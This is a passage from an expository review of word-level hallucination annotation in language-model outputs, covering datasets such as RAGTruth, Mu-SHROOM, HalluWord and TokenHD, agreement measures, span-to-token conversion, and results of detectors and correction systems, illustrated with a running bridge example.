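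| Smallest understandable clause (TokenHD) | "It opened in 1937" | "carries about 9,000 cars a day" | 10 |

The third row is partly a guess, since a RAGTruth annotator could also mark just "1937". The same two errors still cover from 8% to 42% of the answer, depending on the rule, so the share of hallucinated words in one dataset is a poor guide to the share in a dataset that uses a different rule.

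The first two rules give the same annotation for the year but not for the traffic claim, which has no single wrong word. Shi and colleagues wrote their rule for answers about pictures, where a wrong detail often has a correct counterpart, such as two chairs instead of three. For the traffic claim, one annotator might pick "9,000" because numbers are on the list of words that can be wrong, and another might pick "cars" by analogy with the collar. Under the instructions, annotators should also avoid reducing an error to one word if that changes its meaning, so a third could reasonably keep the whole phrase. The second rule is the most useful for editing, because an editor who deleted only "9,000" would be left with "carries about cars a day".

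Annotators can also disagree about how much text to mark as an unsupported claim in other kinds of text. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) gives an example in which four annotators read a sentence that contrasted a study with earlier work. Two marked only the opening words, "In contrast to most prior work", and the other two marked the entire sentence.

Annotators can also correct an answer instead of marking it. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 40 participants rewrote 150 Chinese answers to make them accurate, with four people working on each answer. A word processor tracked the changes, and any text participants deleted counted as hallucinated. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that rewriting identified more hallucinations than marking spans did, with higher agreement.

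Some of the extra hallucinations may not be false, though. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that the film had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant replaced it with the correct film, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so the deletion labels a true statement as a hallucination only because it no longer fits the answer.

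### The main datasets

HaDes (2022), an early dataset with labels below the sentence level, used a language model to replace stretches of text in Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers then judged whether the replacements were hallucinations. FAVA (2024) inserted six types of error into correct passages to train a model that marks and corrects them. For its test set, people annotated real model answers.

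Models made all the errors in RAGTruth without being told to. Its annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects, and saw the source and all six models' answers on one page.

Mu-SHROOM, the dataset for a 2025 competition, covers 14 languages. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, the organizers picked 200 Wikipedia pages and wrote a question about each. Language models answered without seeing the pages, and the organizers kept fluent answers that appeared to contain hallucinations. The annotators could consult all of Wikipedia. For each character, the dataset records the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated and a yes-or-no label based on the majority. The shares preserve disagreement that the majority label hides, but they can't show whether an annotator left a word unmarked because they thought it was correct or because they disagreed about where the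 error ended.

PsiloQA (2025) also covers 14 languages, but GPT-4o annotated it instead of humans. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, other models answered them without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o then marked the errors in their answers.

TokenHD uses four cheaper models as critics. Each critic reads a solution several times and marks the errors, and a token's score is a weighted average over all the readings. The weights are chosen to bring the scores as close as possible to labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. OpenAI's o4-mini has a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30, QwQ-32B about 0.09 and the fourth critic almost zero. If every critic were consistent across readings, a token that only o4-mini marked would score about 0.60, and a token that only the other three marked would score about 0.40, so with a cut-off of 0.5, o4-mini would decide every label. However,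 the detectors are trained on the scores without a cut-off, and Min, Pang and colleagues found that this produced better detectors than training on o4-mini's labels alone.

For HalluWord, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude 5.0 Opus separately annotated answers from six models, using the same instructions. Both saw the picture, the question and a reference answer. They marked exactly the same words in 83.34% of answers, and Shi and colleagues kept those labels. In another 8.23%, the marks partly overlapped, so Shi and colleagues kept the shared words and had people review the rest. People also reviewed the remaining 8.43% of answers. Shi and colleagues dropped 177 answers because they couldn't attribute the errors in long passages to individual words.

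| Dataset | Size | Who marked the errors | Form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers | Two people per answer, sometimes a third | Spans of four types |
| Mu-SHROOM | 14 languages; 150 test answers in Chinese | Up to six people per answer in Chinese | Share of annotators, and majority |
| PsiloQA | 14 languages; 6,988 examples in the English part | GPT-4o | Spans |
| TokenHD | About 49,000 mathematics solutions for training | Four AI models, with repeated readings | Score from 0 to 1 for each token |
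| HalluWord | 91,869 answers about pictures | Two AI models, with people on disagreements | Yes or no for each word |

### From spans to words and tokens

Detectors usually predict a label for each word or token, so a program has to convert the marked spans. Min, Pang and colleagues label a token as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked span at all. Itkin labels a word in RAGTruth as hallucinated only if a span covers more than half of its characters. If all marks begin and end at word boundaries, the two rules give the same labels for whole words. They can differ when a mark covers part of a word:

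| Marked text | Word affected | Characters covered | Any overlap | More than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | "1937" | 1 of 4 | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| "37" | "1937" | 2 of 4 | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| "937" | "1937" | 3 of 4 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "g and carries about 9,000 cars a day" | "long" | 1 of 4 | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |

A precise annotator might mark only the wrong digit, "7". Every word in "It opened in 1937" would then count as correct under the stricter rule. In the last row, the annotator started the selection one letter too early, so the correct word "long" counts as a hallucination under the looser rule.

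Token-level results also depend on where the tokenizer splits the text. If it splits "1937" into "193" and "7", the looser rule labels one token for a mark on "7" and two for a mark on "37". Many tokenizers attach each space to the token after it. If a mark on "about 9,000 cars" included the space after "cars", the looser rule would also label the next token, "a".

Scarecrow avoids partial words by automatically extending each mark to the nearest word boundaries. This is harder in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a case in Mu-SHROOM where the marks covered only the first two characters of 制片人 ("producer"). Itkin's rule would label all three characters, but only if a program had first grouped them into one word.

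Even in English, a dataset needs a definition of a word. HalluWord treats "blue-green" and "3.14" as one word each but "$5" as two. Its rule allows apostrophes, hyphens and full stops inside a word but doesn't cover commas. Read literally, the rule would split "9,000" into "9" and "000", giving the bridge answer 25 words instead of 24.

AI annotators usually copy out the faulty text instead of giving its position, so the copied text then has to be located in the original. Only 64% of the fragments that TokenHD's critics returned matched the original solution exactly. After o4-mini repaired the others in up to three rounds, 98% matched. HalluWord's annotators list each wrong word only once, so if an answer contains "blue" twice and only one is wrong, another model has to work out which.

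Comparing a detector's output with word labels requires converting its token scores to word scores. For detectors that use a model's internal signals, Shi and colleagues average the scores of a word's tokens. For their own OmniDetect, they use the last token's score. If the year 1937 were split into the tokens "193" and "7", with scores of 0.1 and 0.8, the average would be 0.45 and the last token's score would be 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the last-token method would flag the year.

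### Natural and inserted errors

Errors are much easier to label when someone inserts them on purpose. A program can take a correct description of the bridge, change "1931" to "1937" and record the position. The label is exact and costs almost nothing, and the program can make as many examples of a rare error as researchers need.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to insert 11 types of error into correct outputs from a range of tasks, including summaries, dialogue and mathematics. GPT-4o also checked the results, and the 82.3% that passed were combined with some correct outputs to give 90,172 training samples. For the test set, two volunteers checked 1,240 samples, and only 66.37% met the criteria and matched the intended error type. Where the volunteers disagreed, they edited the output until it fitted. The training samples had no such human check, so many probably have similar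 faults.

Even well-made insertions can differ from the errors that models make. Niu and colleagues warned in an early version of their paper that inserted errors may not follow the same distribution as natural ones. This is partly because the surrounding text isn't adjusted to fit an inserted error. If a correct description has a bridge opening in 1931 and turning 50 in 1981, changing only the first year creates a contradiction that a detector can find without the source. A model that generated "1937" itself might well have gone on to write "1987". A model may also give an inserted year a low token probability, whereas it may have given a high one to a wrong year it generated itself.

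Natural errors also have drawbacks. They go out of date, and RAGTruth's errors come from models released in 2023. They are also sparse, so annotators spend most of their time reading correct text. Mu-SHROOM's organizers reduced this problem by selecting answers that seemed wrong. PsiloQA's models had to answer without the passages, and Itkin reports that 53% of the words in the English part are hallucinated, compared with 5.6% in RAGTruth. The errors in Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA may be natural, but their frequency doesn't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

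When natural errors are too expensive to label for training, a sensible compromise is to train on inserted errors and test on natural ones, as FAVA did. Testing on inserted errors can't show whether a detector has learned to recognize hallucinations or only the error patterns of the model that inserted them.

### People and models as annotators

Annotating a large dataset by hand is expensive. Niu and colleagues paid RAGTruth's annotators $25 an hour for 35,580 readings, two per answer. Participants in the rewriting experiment took about four minutes per answer. At that pace, RAGTruth would have cost about $60,000 before any third reviews, although its annotators had the source in front of them and were probably faster. For HalluWord, people reviewed only about 15,300 of the 91,869 answers, and in about half of those they had to check only the disputed words. Cost also limits machine annotation.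 Min, Pang and colleagues used GPT-5 and o3 only for their small test sets because labelling the training data with them would have been too expensive.

Human labels can also be wrong. *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2024) reports wrong annotations and damaged sources in the dataset, including a passage on reheating chicken that jumps from step 1 to a fragment of step 4. The paper promotes a system that it claims never hallucinates on RAGTruth, so its criticism of the labels should be treated with some caution. But Niu and colleagues' figures also suggest that some labels were corrected. The first version of the dataset had 17,838 answers, 7,918 of them hallucinated, and the published version has 17,790 and 7,664. Even if all 48 removed answers were hallucinated, at least 206 others must have lost all their hallucination marks.

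People get tired and overlook small errors, but they often overlook different ones, so a second reader can catch some of them. Two language models, however, may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. If each model misses 10% of errors, both miss 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same errors, and then no disagreement alerts a human reviewer. In TokenHD, the two critics with the most weight, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI, as do the two models that supplied the target labels, so the critics' high weights may partly reflect shared habits rather than accuracy.

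Human checks of machine labels often don't show how many errors the labels missed. People gave TokenHD's labels an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, but they rated finished labels with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes it easier to overlook an error that the labels also missed. Shi and colleagues had people audit 300 answers from HalluWord, but only answers in which both AI annotators had marked overlapping words. The auditors could identify bad marks and unsuitable questions, and they found five such questions, but they couldn't estimate how many errors both models had missed. People would have to check a random sample of the answers in which neither model marked anything to estimate that.

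## Whether annotators agree, and errors that no word carries

A second annotator can catch errors that the first one missed, but their marks can be hard to compare. Suppose one annotator marks "1937" and "carries about 9,000 cars a day" in the bridge answer, and another marks "1937" and "9,000". They have found the same two errors, and both would call the first sentence supported and the other two hallucinated. They differ only on how much of the traffic claim to mark.

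The usual measure for spans is intersection over union (IoU), the number of words that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The first annotator marked seven words and the second marked two of the same seven, so the IoU is 2/7, or 0.29. For kappa, which corrects for chance, the words that neither marked also count. The annotators gave the same label to 19 of the 24 words. By chance they would agree on (7/24 × 2/24) + (17/24 × 22/24), or 67.4%. The same pair of annotations can therefore look excellent or poor:

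| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence verdicts | 3/3 | 100% |
| Same errors found | 2/2 | 100% |
| Same word labels | 19/24 | 79% |
| F1 (twice the shared words, divided by both totals) | 2 × 2/(7 + 2) | 0.44 |
| Kappa for words | (0.792 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674) | 0.36 |
| IoU | 2/7 | 0.29 |

Suppose a third annotator overlooks the wrong year and marks only "carries about 9,000 cars a day". The third annotator's IoU with the first is 6/7, or 0.86, and their kappa is 0.89. The third annotator missed half of the errors but scores far better than the second, who missed none, because the traffic claim has more words than the year.

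Reporting two figures would avoid this: the number of errors both people found, and how closely their marks overlap on each one. A program can first match any marks that share a word and count the matches, then measure the overlap within each matched pair. The first two annotators match on both errors, with overlaps of 1 for the year and 1/6 for the traffic claim. The first and third match on one of the two errors, with an overlap of 1.

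Annotators sometimes disagree about where a marked passage starts and ends, and sometimes about whether there is an error at all. The four annotators in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* disagreed about the length of a contrast with earlier work. In another sentence from that dataset, three of them marked exactly "multilingual BERT" as an unsupported claim and the fourth marked nothing.

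### Measured agreement

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, measured the two kinds separately. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian to questions about pictures. Three people marked each answer. Five models wrote 18,400 of the answers. Half of those were a random sample, and one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, preselected the other half to give a better balance of error types. People wrote the remaining 1,600 answers with deliberate mistakes.

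Agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41 for the random answers, 0.46 for the preselected ones and 0.57 for the human-written ones. This measure sets chance agreement at 50%, so pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 70.5%, 73% and 78.5% of answers respectively. The human-written errors were probably easier to agree on partly because the writers had to insert mistakes that a reader could spot from the picture alone.

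The average IoU for the position of errors in the preselected answers was 0.42, or 0.31 when the annotators also had to choose the same error type. They were told to mark only the minimum number of characters that someone would need to edit or delete, but they still disagreed on the boundaries. All three annotators found a hallucination in a French answer that says a black sheep is grazing, but they marked 90, 111 and all 168 of its characters, with only 74 in common.

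*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes a detector built for this dataset, reports that 80–86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators. A tenth of the answers contain more than half of these characters, so a few very long marks have a large effect on this figure. The paper identifies two recurring inconsistencies. Annotators differed on whether to mark accurate description attached to a wrongly identified detail, which is a disagreement about where a hallucination starts and ends. They also differed on whether to mark true general knowledge that the picture can't confirm, which is a disagreement about what counts as a hallucination.

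Reported agreement is much higher for other datasets, but their annotators had easier or different tasks. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two people judged whole answers against verified ones. For *Halluverse-M3* (2026), Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues showed annotators a correct text beside a copy with one inserted error and asked them to identify the type of error. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), reviewers checked labels and spans that experts had already made, and accepting an existing mark is easier than choosing the same one independently.

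| Study | What annotators compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Verdicts on whole answers | Kappa 0.94–0.98 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Type of one inserted error | Kappa 0.74 (Hindi) to 0.83 (English) |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Verdicts; spans already marked by experts | Kappa 0.92; IoU 0.83 |
| Niu and colleagues (RAGTruth) | Verdicts; spans | 91.8%; 78.8% |
| Shi and colleagues (HalluWord) | Word labels from two AI models | Identical in 83.34% of answers |
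| Mickus and colleagues (SHEEP, preselected answers) | Verdicts; spans | 0.46; IoU 0.42 |

RAGTruth's figures are raw percentages, not corrected for chance, so the table can't be read as a ranking. If each annotator flagged about 43% of the answers, the share flagged in the final labels, chance alone would produce 51% agreement on the verdicts, and 91.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83.

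The HalluWord figure needs a different adjustment, because about 57% of the dataset's answers have no hallucinated word in the final labels, so most of the identical pairs must be ones in which neither model marked anything. The models agreed exactly on roughly 61–68% of the answers in which at least one of them marked something, depending on how many of the blank labels came from the human review. IoU is also undefined (0/0) when neither annotator marks anything, and counting these cases as perfect overlap gives a higher average than leaving them out.

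Detectors and people also mark different boundaries. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares a detector based on GPT-5-mini with human labels. When their spans overlapped, the detector's were on average 23 words longer than the human ones if it marked too much, and 31 words shorter if it marked too little. The detector completely missed 2,524 human spans, but GPT-5.4 classified 64% of these as labelling errors by the annotators. That percentage is only suggestive, because GPT-5.4 was judging disputes between people and another OpenAI model.

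### Correcting the text instead of marking it

Liu, Chen and colleagues had people rewrite answers, hoping to get better agreement. They argue that someone who scans a text and marks errors never sees how the corrected version would read, and may overlook small mistakes as attention fades. The answers came from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM. Four people corrected each answer, two using Google to check facts and two using GPT-4o. They had to keep the original structure and style where possible and were not allowed to paste in text from either tool.

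The comparison used the spans that Mu-SHROOM's own annotators, up to six per answer, had already marked. This is the average number of tokens per answer that counted as hallucinated, depending on how many annotators had to mark or delete them:

| Agreement required | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of annotators | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| All | 30.20 | 156.75 |

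Requiring all of the annotators to agree, instead of half, removes 85% of the tokens from the marked spans but only 42% from the rewritten answers. In one answer, a list of films ended in nonsense such as "(18% White)". All the rewriters deleted it, but some of Mu-SHROOM's annotators left parts of it unmarked and treated symbols such as "%" inconsistently.

For each token, Liu, Chen and colleagues also calculated the share of pairs of annotators who made the same choice. If *k* of *n* annotators mark a token, that share is

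*a* = 1 − *k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

When one rewriter out of four deletes a token, three of the six pairs disagree, so *a* is 0.5. The average was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking spans. (Elsewhere the paper gives 79.61% for rewriting.)

The agreement figure for spans is strangely low, below the 50% that annotators would reach by tossing a coin for each token. This could happen if some annotators marked many tokens and others very few, or if the calculation left out tokens that nobody marked. In the second case, the two averages would not be comparable.

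Besides using a different method, Mu-SHROOM had different annotators, and they checked facts in Wikipedia, which Liu, Chen and colleagues consider harder to search. Unanimity is also harder to reach with six people than with four. If each annotator independently caught a given error 90% of the time, all four would catch it in 66% of cases and all six in 53%. This difference contributes to the fivefold gap in the bottom row but is too small to explain it on its own.

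The choice of tool made no significant difference among the rewriters. Rewriters without a computing background, mostly from the humanities, deleted about 25% more tokens than the others, perhaps because many of the questions were about history or art. Subject knowledge may therefore affect what people mark as much as the instructions do.

Rewriting probably helps annotators decide where an error starts and ends, because the corrected sentence has to read properly. But if one annotator finds the real traffic figure for the bridge and another doesn't, the first may replace a single word while the second deletes the whole phrase. A proper test would randomly assign similar annotators to either mark or rewrite the same answers, using the same tools.

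### Smaller units with fixed boundaries

Although annotators agree poorly on spans, judging smaller units can reduce disagreement. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied 120 long summaries of stories and biomedical articles. They compared ratings of a whole summary with a method in which three annotators judged each clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. Judging clauses reduced the average standard deviation between annotators' scores, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 14.0 to 7.8 across all three sets of summaries.

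The researchers had already divided the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, so these annotators did not choose any boundaries. That removes the dispute about "9,000" and may be a large part of why the finer unit worked. Krishna and colleagues did not divide the text further, into words or numbers, because of the cost.

Similar scores also don't prove that annotators found the same errors. If one person rejects only the claim about the bridge's opening year and another rejects only the traffic claim, both score the answer 75%. *LongEval* provides good evidence that judging individual clauses gives reliable scores for summaries, but weaker evidence that annotators agree on where the errors are.

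### Claims, not words, are true or false

Even if annotators agreed perfectly on where each error begins and ends, a more basic objection would remain, which is that word-level labels judge individual words when only claims can be true or false. The number "9,000", for example, is neither true nor false until a sentence uses it to say something.

Abdaljalil and colleagues define hallucination in terms of propositions rather than words. Each proposition consists of a relation, the things it relates, and optional details such as dates. For example, the bridge answer includes ⟨opened; Harlan Bridge; 1937⟩. If P(*y*) is the set of propositions in the output and P(*y*\*) is the set in the reference, the output contains a hallucination when at least one member of P(*y*) is missing from P(*y*\*).

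This helps explain why the two annotators agreed about the year but not about the traffic. The reference contains a matching claim with 1931 in place of 1937, so comparing the two isolates one word, but it contains nothing to compare with the traffic claim.

Some errors are harder still to locate. Here are six that a model might make about the bridge, each with its own invented source:

| Error | Source | Answer | What an annotator could mark |
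|---|---|---|---|
| Added negation | It is open to lorries. | It is not open to lorries. | "not" |
| Dropped negation | It is not open to lorries. | It is open to lorries. | "open", or the whole claim |
| Wrong inference | It opened in 1931. It is green. | It opened in 1931, so it is green. | "so" |
| False implication | All its cables passed inspection. | Some of its cables passed inspection. | "Some" |
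| Misleading order | It closed for repairs in 1950. A ship hit it in 1962. | A ship hit it. It closed for repairs. | Nothing |
| Omission | It opened in 1931 and closed for good in 2019. | It opened in 1931. | Nothing |

**Negation.** HalluWord's instructions allow annotators to mark negation words. When a model said that no vehicle was visible in a picture of a bicycle, "no" was marked. When a model wrongly omits "not", there is no negation word to mark, so the annotator has to mark a neighbouring word that would be correct if the "not" were there.

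Marking the word "so" as an error works only if the annotator is sure that the conclusion doesn't follow. Mickus and colleagues tell annotators to accept "He looks sad because he lost his job" if the picture shows, for example, a termination notice and a man packing up his office. Without such clues, the same sentence would contain a hallucination. Annotators who agree on where an error starts and ends can still disagree about how much evidence an inference needs.

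The sentence about the cables is literally true, since if all of them passed, some did. But most readers would conclude that others failed, so "some" is the word to change. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues call this kind of error subtle conflict. It often involves replacing a term with one that has different implications.

In the example of misleading order, both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the collision caused the closure. If the answer had said "A ship hit it, and then it closed for repairs", an annotator could mark "then". Without that word, the reader still infers the false claim, but no word states it, and checking the two stated claims separately would not reveal it either.

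An answer that omits the bridge's closure passes Abdaljalil and colleagues' test because it leaves out a proposition without adding one. Mickus and colleagues judge whether an answer is correct, not whether it describes everything in the picture. An omission is therefore not a hallucination under these definitions, although this one would badly mislead someone planning to drive across the bridge. Liu, Chen and colleagues found no clear case in which a participant corrected a hallucination only by inserting text, but they had asked people to correct mistakes, not to look for missing information.

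Word-level labels can still be useful, even though the objection is right about what can be true or false. A mark on "1937" can mean that the error is in that word and an editor should check it. That reading works for the first four rows of the table, though awkwardly for the dropped "not". In the last two rows, checking stated claims works no better than marking words.

### How common such errors are

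Shi and colleagues dropped 177 answers from HalluWord, 0.19% of those they had collected, because they couldn't trace the errors to individual words. The share may be this low because the answers average about nine words, which leaves little room for a misleading sequence of events.

The instructions also made it hard for the annotators to report such errors. An AI annotator that judged an answer hallucinated had to copy at least one wrong word or phrase from it. If it noticed a false impression but no wrong word, it had to pick a word anyway or report no hallucination. The 0.19% therefore includes only the cases that reviewers noticed and could not resolve. A better estimate would require people to read a random sample of longer answers and record misleading passages before marking any words.

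### Keeping more than one kind of label

One response to disagreement is to record it. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), an earlier competition by some of the researchers behind Mu-SHROOM, had five people judge whether each output was a hallucination and recorded the share who said yes. The organizers reviewed 200 judgements from selected annotators and could reconstruct a reasonable argument for each, so carelessness did not explain all of the disagreement. Mu-SHROOM and SHEEP do the same for stretches of text. For the two annotators of the bridge answer, "1937" and "9,000" would get a soft label of 1, and the other five words of the traffic claim would get 0.5.

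With so few annotators, soft labels are rough. If half of all qualified people would mark a word, three annotators will still all agree one time in four, and five will all agree one time in 16. The SemEval organizers could not rule out that a larger group would have split less evenly on their items. Soft labels also don't help with errors that no word carries, because every word in a misleading sequence would still get a soft label of 0.

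Linking each span to a claim deals with more of the problem. An annotator could write "The bridge carries about 9,000 cars a day: unsupported" and attach whichever words seem best. Researchers could then measure agreement on the claims first and on the words second, and the two annotators would agree on both errors in the bridge answer. An annotator could also mark a false implication by writing "The collision caused the closure: contradicted" and linking it to both sentences. For an omission, the annotator could link the claim to the source passage that the answer left out. This format requires more writing, and annotators may also disagree about how to divide the text into claims.

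An easier option is to add separate verdicts for each sentence and for the whole answer, where annotators could choose "misleading" without marking any word. This would break the rule that a sentence is hallucinated only if at least one of its words is, so a program could not work out the verdicts from the word labels. Annotators would probably agree less on these verdicts than on wrong dates, as with Reiter's misleading truths. Keeping the two sets of labels separate would stop that disagreement from affecting the labels for plain errors such as "1937".

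## What word-level labels improve in practice

Word-level labels take more work than coarser ones, and annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Whether they are worth the extra work depends on how much they help people detect and correct errors, train models and warn readers. A fair test would use the same answers and model and change only how much text each label covers, but few studies have done this.

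### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a detector flags "1937", "412" and "9,000" in the bridge answer, and the annotators had marked seven words, "1937" and "carries about 9,000 cars a day". Two of the flags are right, "412" is a false alarm, and the detector has missed five words. Precision is the share of flagged words that are hallucinated, here 2/3 or 67%. Recall is the share of hallucinated words that the detector flagged, here 2/7 or 29%. F1 combines the two:

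F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed words. The detector scores 4/(4 + 1 + 5), or 40%. Correct words that it leaves unflagged do not affect the score.

At sentence level the same three flags earn full marks, because they fall in the second and third sentences, which both contain an error. The table compares this detector with a program that flags everything:

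| Detector | F1 for words | F1 for sentences | F1 for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags "1937", "412" and "9,000" | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags every word | 45% | 80% | 100% |

Word-level and sentence-level F1 scores can't be compared directly. The word-level score depends on how much text the annotators marked, and it is usually lower because hallucinated words are much rarer than hallucinated answers. In RAGTruth as a whole, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 60% for answers but only 11% for words.

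### Detecting the wrong words

A detector scores each word and flags those whose scores pass a cut-off. The simplest score comes from the probability that the answering model gave to each token, on the assumption that unlikely tokens are more likely to be wrong. A probe is a small classifier trained on word-level labels to recognize errors from the answering model's internal signals. A developer can also prompt another language model to list the wrong words, or fine-tune that model to output a probability of error for each word.

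Shi and colleagues tried all of these on HalluWord's answers about pictures. The scores below are averages over five answering models, and the first row is worked out from the share of words that are hallucinated:

| Method | F1 for words |
|---|---|
| Flag every word | about 17% |
| Token probability | 25.8% |
| Best trained probes | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 57.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted | 70.5% |
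| OmniDetect (Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned) | 70.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol helped make the labels, so its score may partly reflect agreement with its own judgments, although it also had the reference answers when annotating. On answers from a sixth model, whose labels OmniDetect was not trained on, OmniDetect scored 64.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.8%.

Training on word-level labels raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 57.6% to 68.1%. A second stage, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that could see the reference answers, raised it to 70.1%. But Shi and colleagues did not train a version on response-level labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on marking individual words.

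Min and colleagues compared TokenHD with process reward models, which are trained on coarser labels and score each step of a mathematical solution. On wrong solutions from the Math-500 set, the 8-billion-parameter version of TokenHD had a token-level F1 of 64.6%, against 34.6% for a process reward model with 72 billion parameters. The gap ranged from 30 to 57 points across five test sets.

Part of that gap arises because Min and colleagues gave every token in a step the process reward model's score for the whole step. Scored this way, even a perfect sentence-level detector would have an F1 of only 61% on the bridge answer, because it would flag 16 words, only 7 of which are wrong. The comparison shows that step scores are a poor way to locate wrong tokens, but not that TokenHD is better at telling which steps are wrong.

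The same detector can look good or mediocre depending on the size of the unit it is scored on. In 2024, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth's marked spans. The model reached an F1 of 78.7% for whole responses but 52.7% for spans, which they measured in characters. GPT-4-turbo, which they only prompted, scored 63.4% and 28.3%. At the span level, it found 60.9% of the hallucinated text, but only 18.4% of what it flagged was hallucinated. Later systems have raised the span score only modestly, to between 58% and 59%, according to Itkin. *FRED* (2025), which describes a system for detecting and editing errors in financial text, reports a similar difference on FAVA's data, where OpenAI's o3 scored 89.7% at detecting whether there was an error and 67.2% on errors about entities.

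The closest thing to a fair test of label size is in *HARPO* (2026). One version of its detector learned from both response verdicts and marked spans, and the other only from response verdicts. On RAGTruth they scored:

| Training labels | F1 for responses | F1 for spans |
|---|---|---|
| Response verdicts only | 77.40% | 44.43% |
| Response verdicts and spans | 78.08% | 50.38% |

The span labels improved the detector's ability to locate errors by about six points but barely changed its ability to recognize a hallucinated response. A developer who only needs to withhold bad answers would have little reason to pay for them. The span labels also didn't guarantee the best result for spans. On question answering, ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached a span F1 of 61.26%, compared with 53.63% for reinforcement learning with both kinds of label.

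Word-level labels let a detector learn how errors continue from one word to the next. Itkin compared a classifier that judged each word separately with a small network that read the whole sequence in both directions. Both used the same 33 measurements per word. The classifier's AUROC was 0.730 and the network's was 0.840, but the network's F1 for words was only about 24%. When just 5.6% of words are wrong, a detector that ranks them well can still produce many false alarms.

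### Reading one model's errors in another model

A probe normally needs access to the internal signals of the model that wrote the answer, which rules out most commercial chatbots. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, instead passed one model's answer through a second model and used the second model's signals to look for errors. Their classifier labelled each token as outside a hallucination, the first token of one, or a continuation. They found that the second model's signals could reveal where hallucinations start as well as the original model's, or better, even when the second model was smaller.

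If this holds for larger models, a small open model could check answers from a closed one. The errors were still hard to find. When Gupta and Buscaldi used each model's own signals, the best F1 for first tokens was 0.35 for SmolLM2, 0.34 for TinyLlama and 0.28 for Mistral-7B. Mistral's test set had only 57 such tokens among 11,914, so a few more or fewer detections would noticeably change its score. On SmolLM2, an existing attention-based method also did slightly better than their most elaborate classifier, scoring 0.371 against 0.362 on a measure that considers every cut-off. Random guessing scores 0.024 on that measure.

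This classifier could not have been trained on sentence-level labels, because they don't record where an error starts. But annotators who find the same error often disagree about which word it starts at, so the starting points the classifier learns to predict are among the least reliable parts of word-level annotation.

Shi and colleagues tried a different way to avoid new annotation. They trained a probe on one model's labelled answers, then learned to translate another model's internal signals into a form the probe could use. The translation needed no hallucination labels for the second model. Each of the six models' probes averaged an F1 between 49% and 54% on the other five models, well below OmniDetect but far above token probability.

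### Correcting the marked words

Locating an error should make it easier to fix. FAVA, the system in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), retrieves documents about the answer. An editing model then rewrites the answer, marking the corrections and error types in the text. Prompting ChatGPT to make such detailed edits worked poorly, so FAVA uses a smaller, fine-tuned model instead.

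HAD, the system from Xu and colleagues, identifies the type of error, extracts the faulty span and writes a corrected answer in one pass. In one example, an answer lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as pre-trained language models. HAD marks "TF-IDF" as the error and replaces it with "RoBERTa". On the researchers' own test set, the 14-billion-parameter version of HAD scored 78.0% for correction, compared with 66.3% for FAVA.

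These correction scores measure how many words the corrected output shares with a reference text, not the share of answers that became accurate. If the comparison covers the whole text, the example would match 13 of its 14 words, or 93%, even if left unchanged. HAD also handles only one faulty span per output, so the bridge answer would have to be split up for HAD to correct both the year and the traffic figure.

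Xu and colleagues' results also show why marking an error's location may not be enough. When they gave HAD passages retrieved from Wikipedia, its F1 for recognizing one type of error, misinterpreted or confused facts, rose from 26.9% to 52.2%. In the bridge example, a mark on "1937" shows an editor what to change, but the editor still needs the source to learn that the year should be 1931.

Min and colleagues tested whether finer marks lead to more successful corrections. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to three attempts to fix its own wrong mathematics solutions:

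| Information supplied | Fixed in three attempts | Fixed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 19.1% | 8.9% |
| Suspect tokens from TokenHD | 19.9% | 11.4% |
| Errors from the reference labels | 20.3% | 14.4% |

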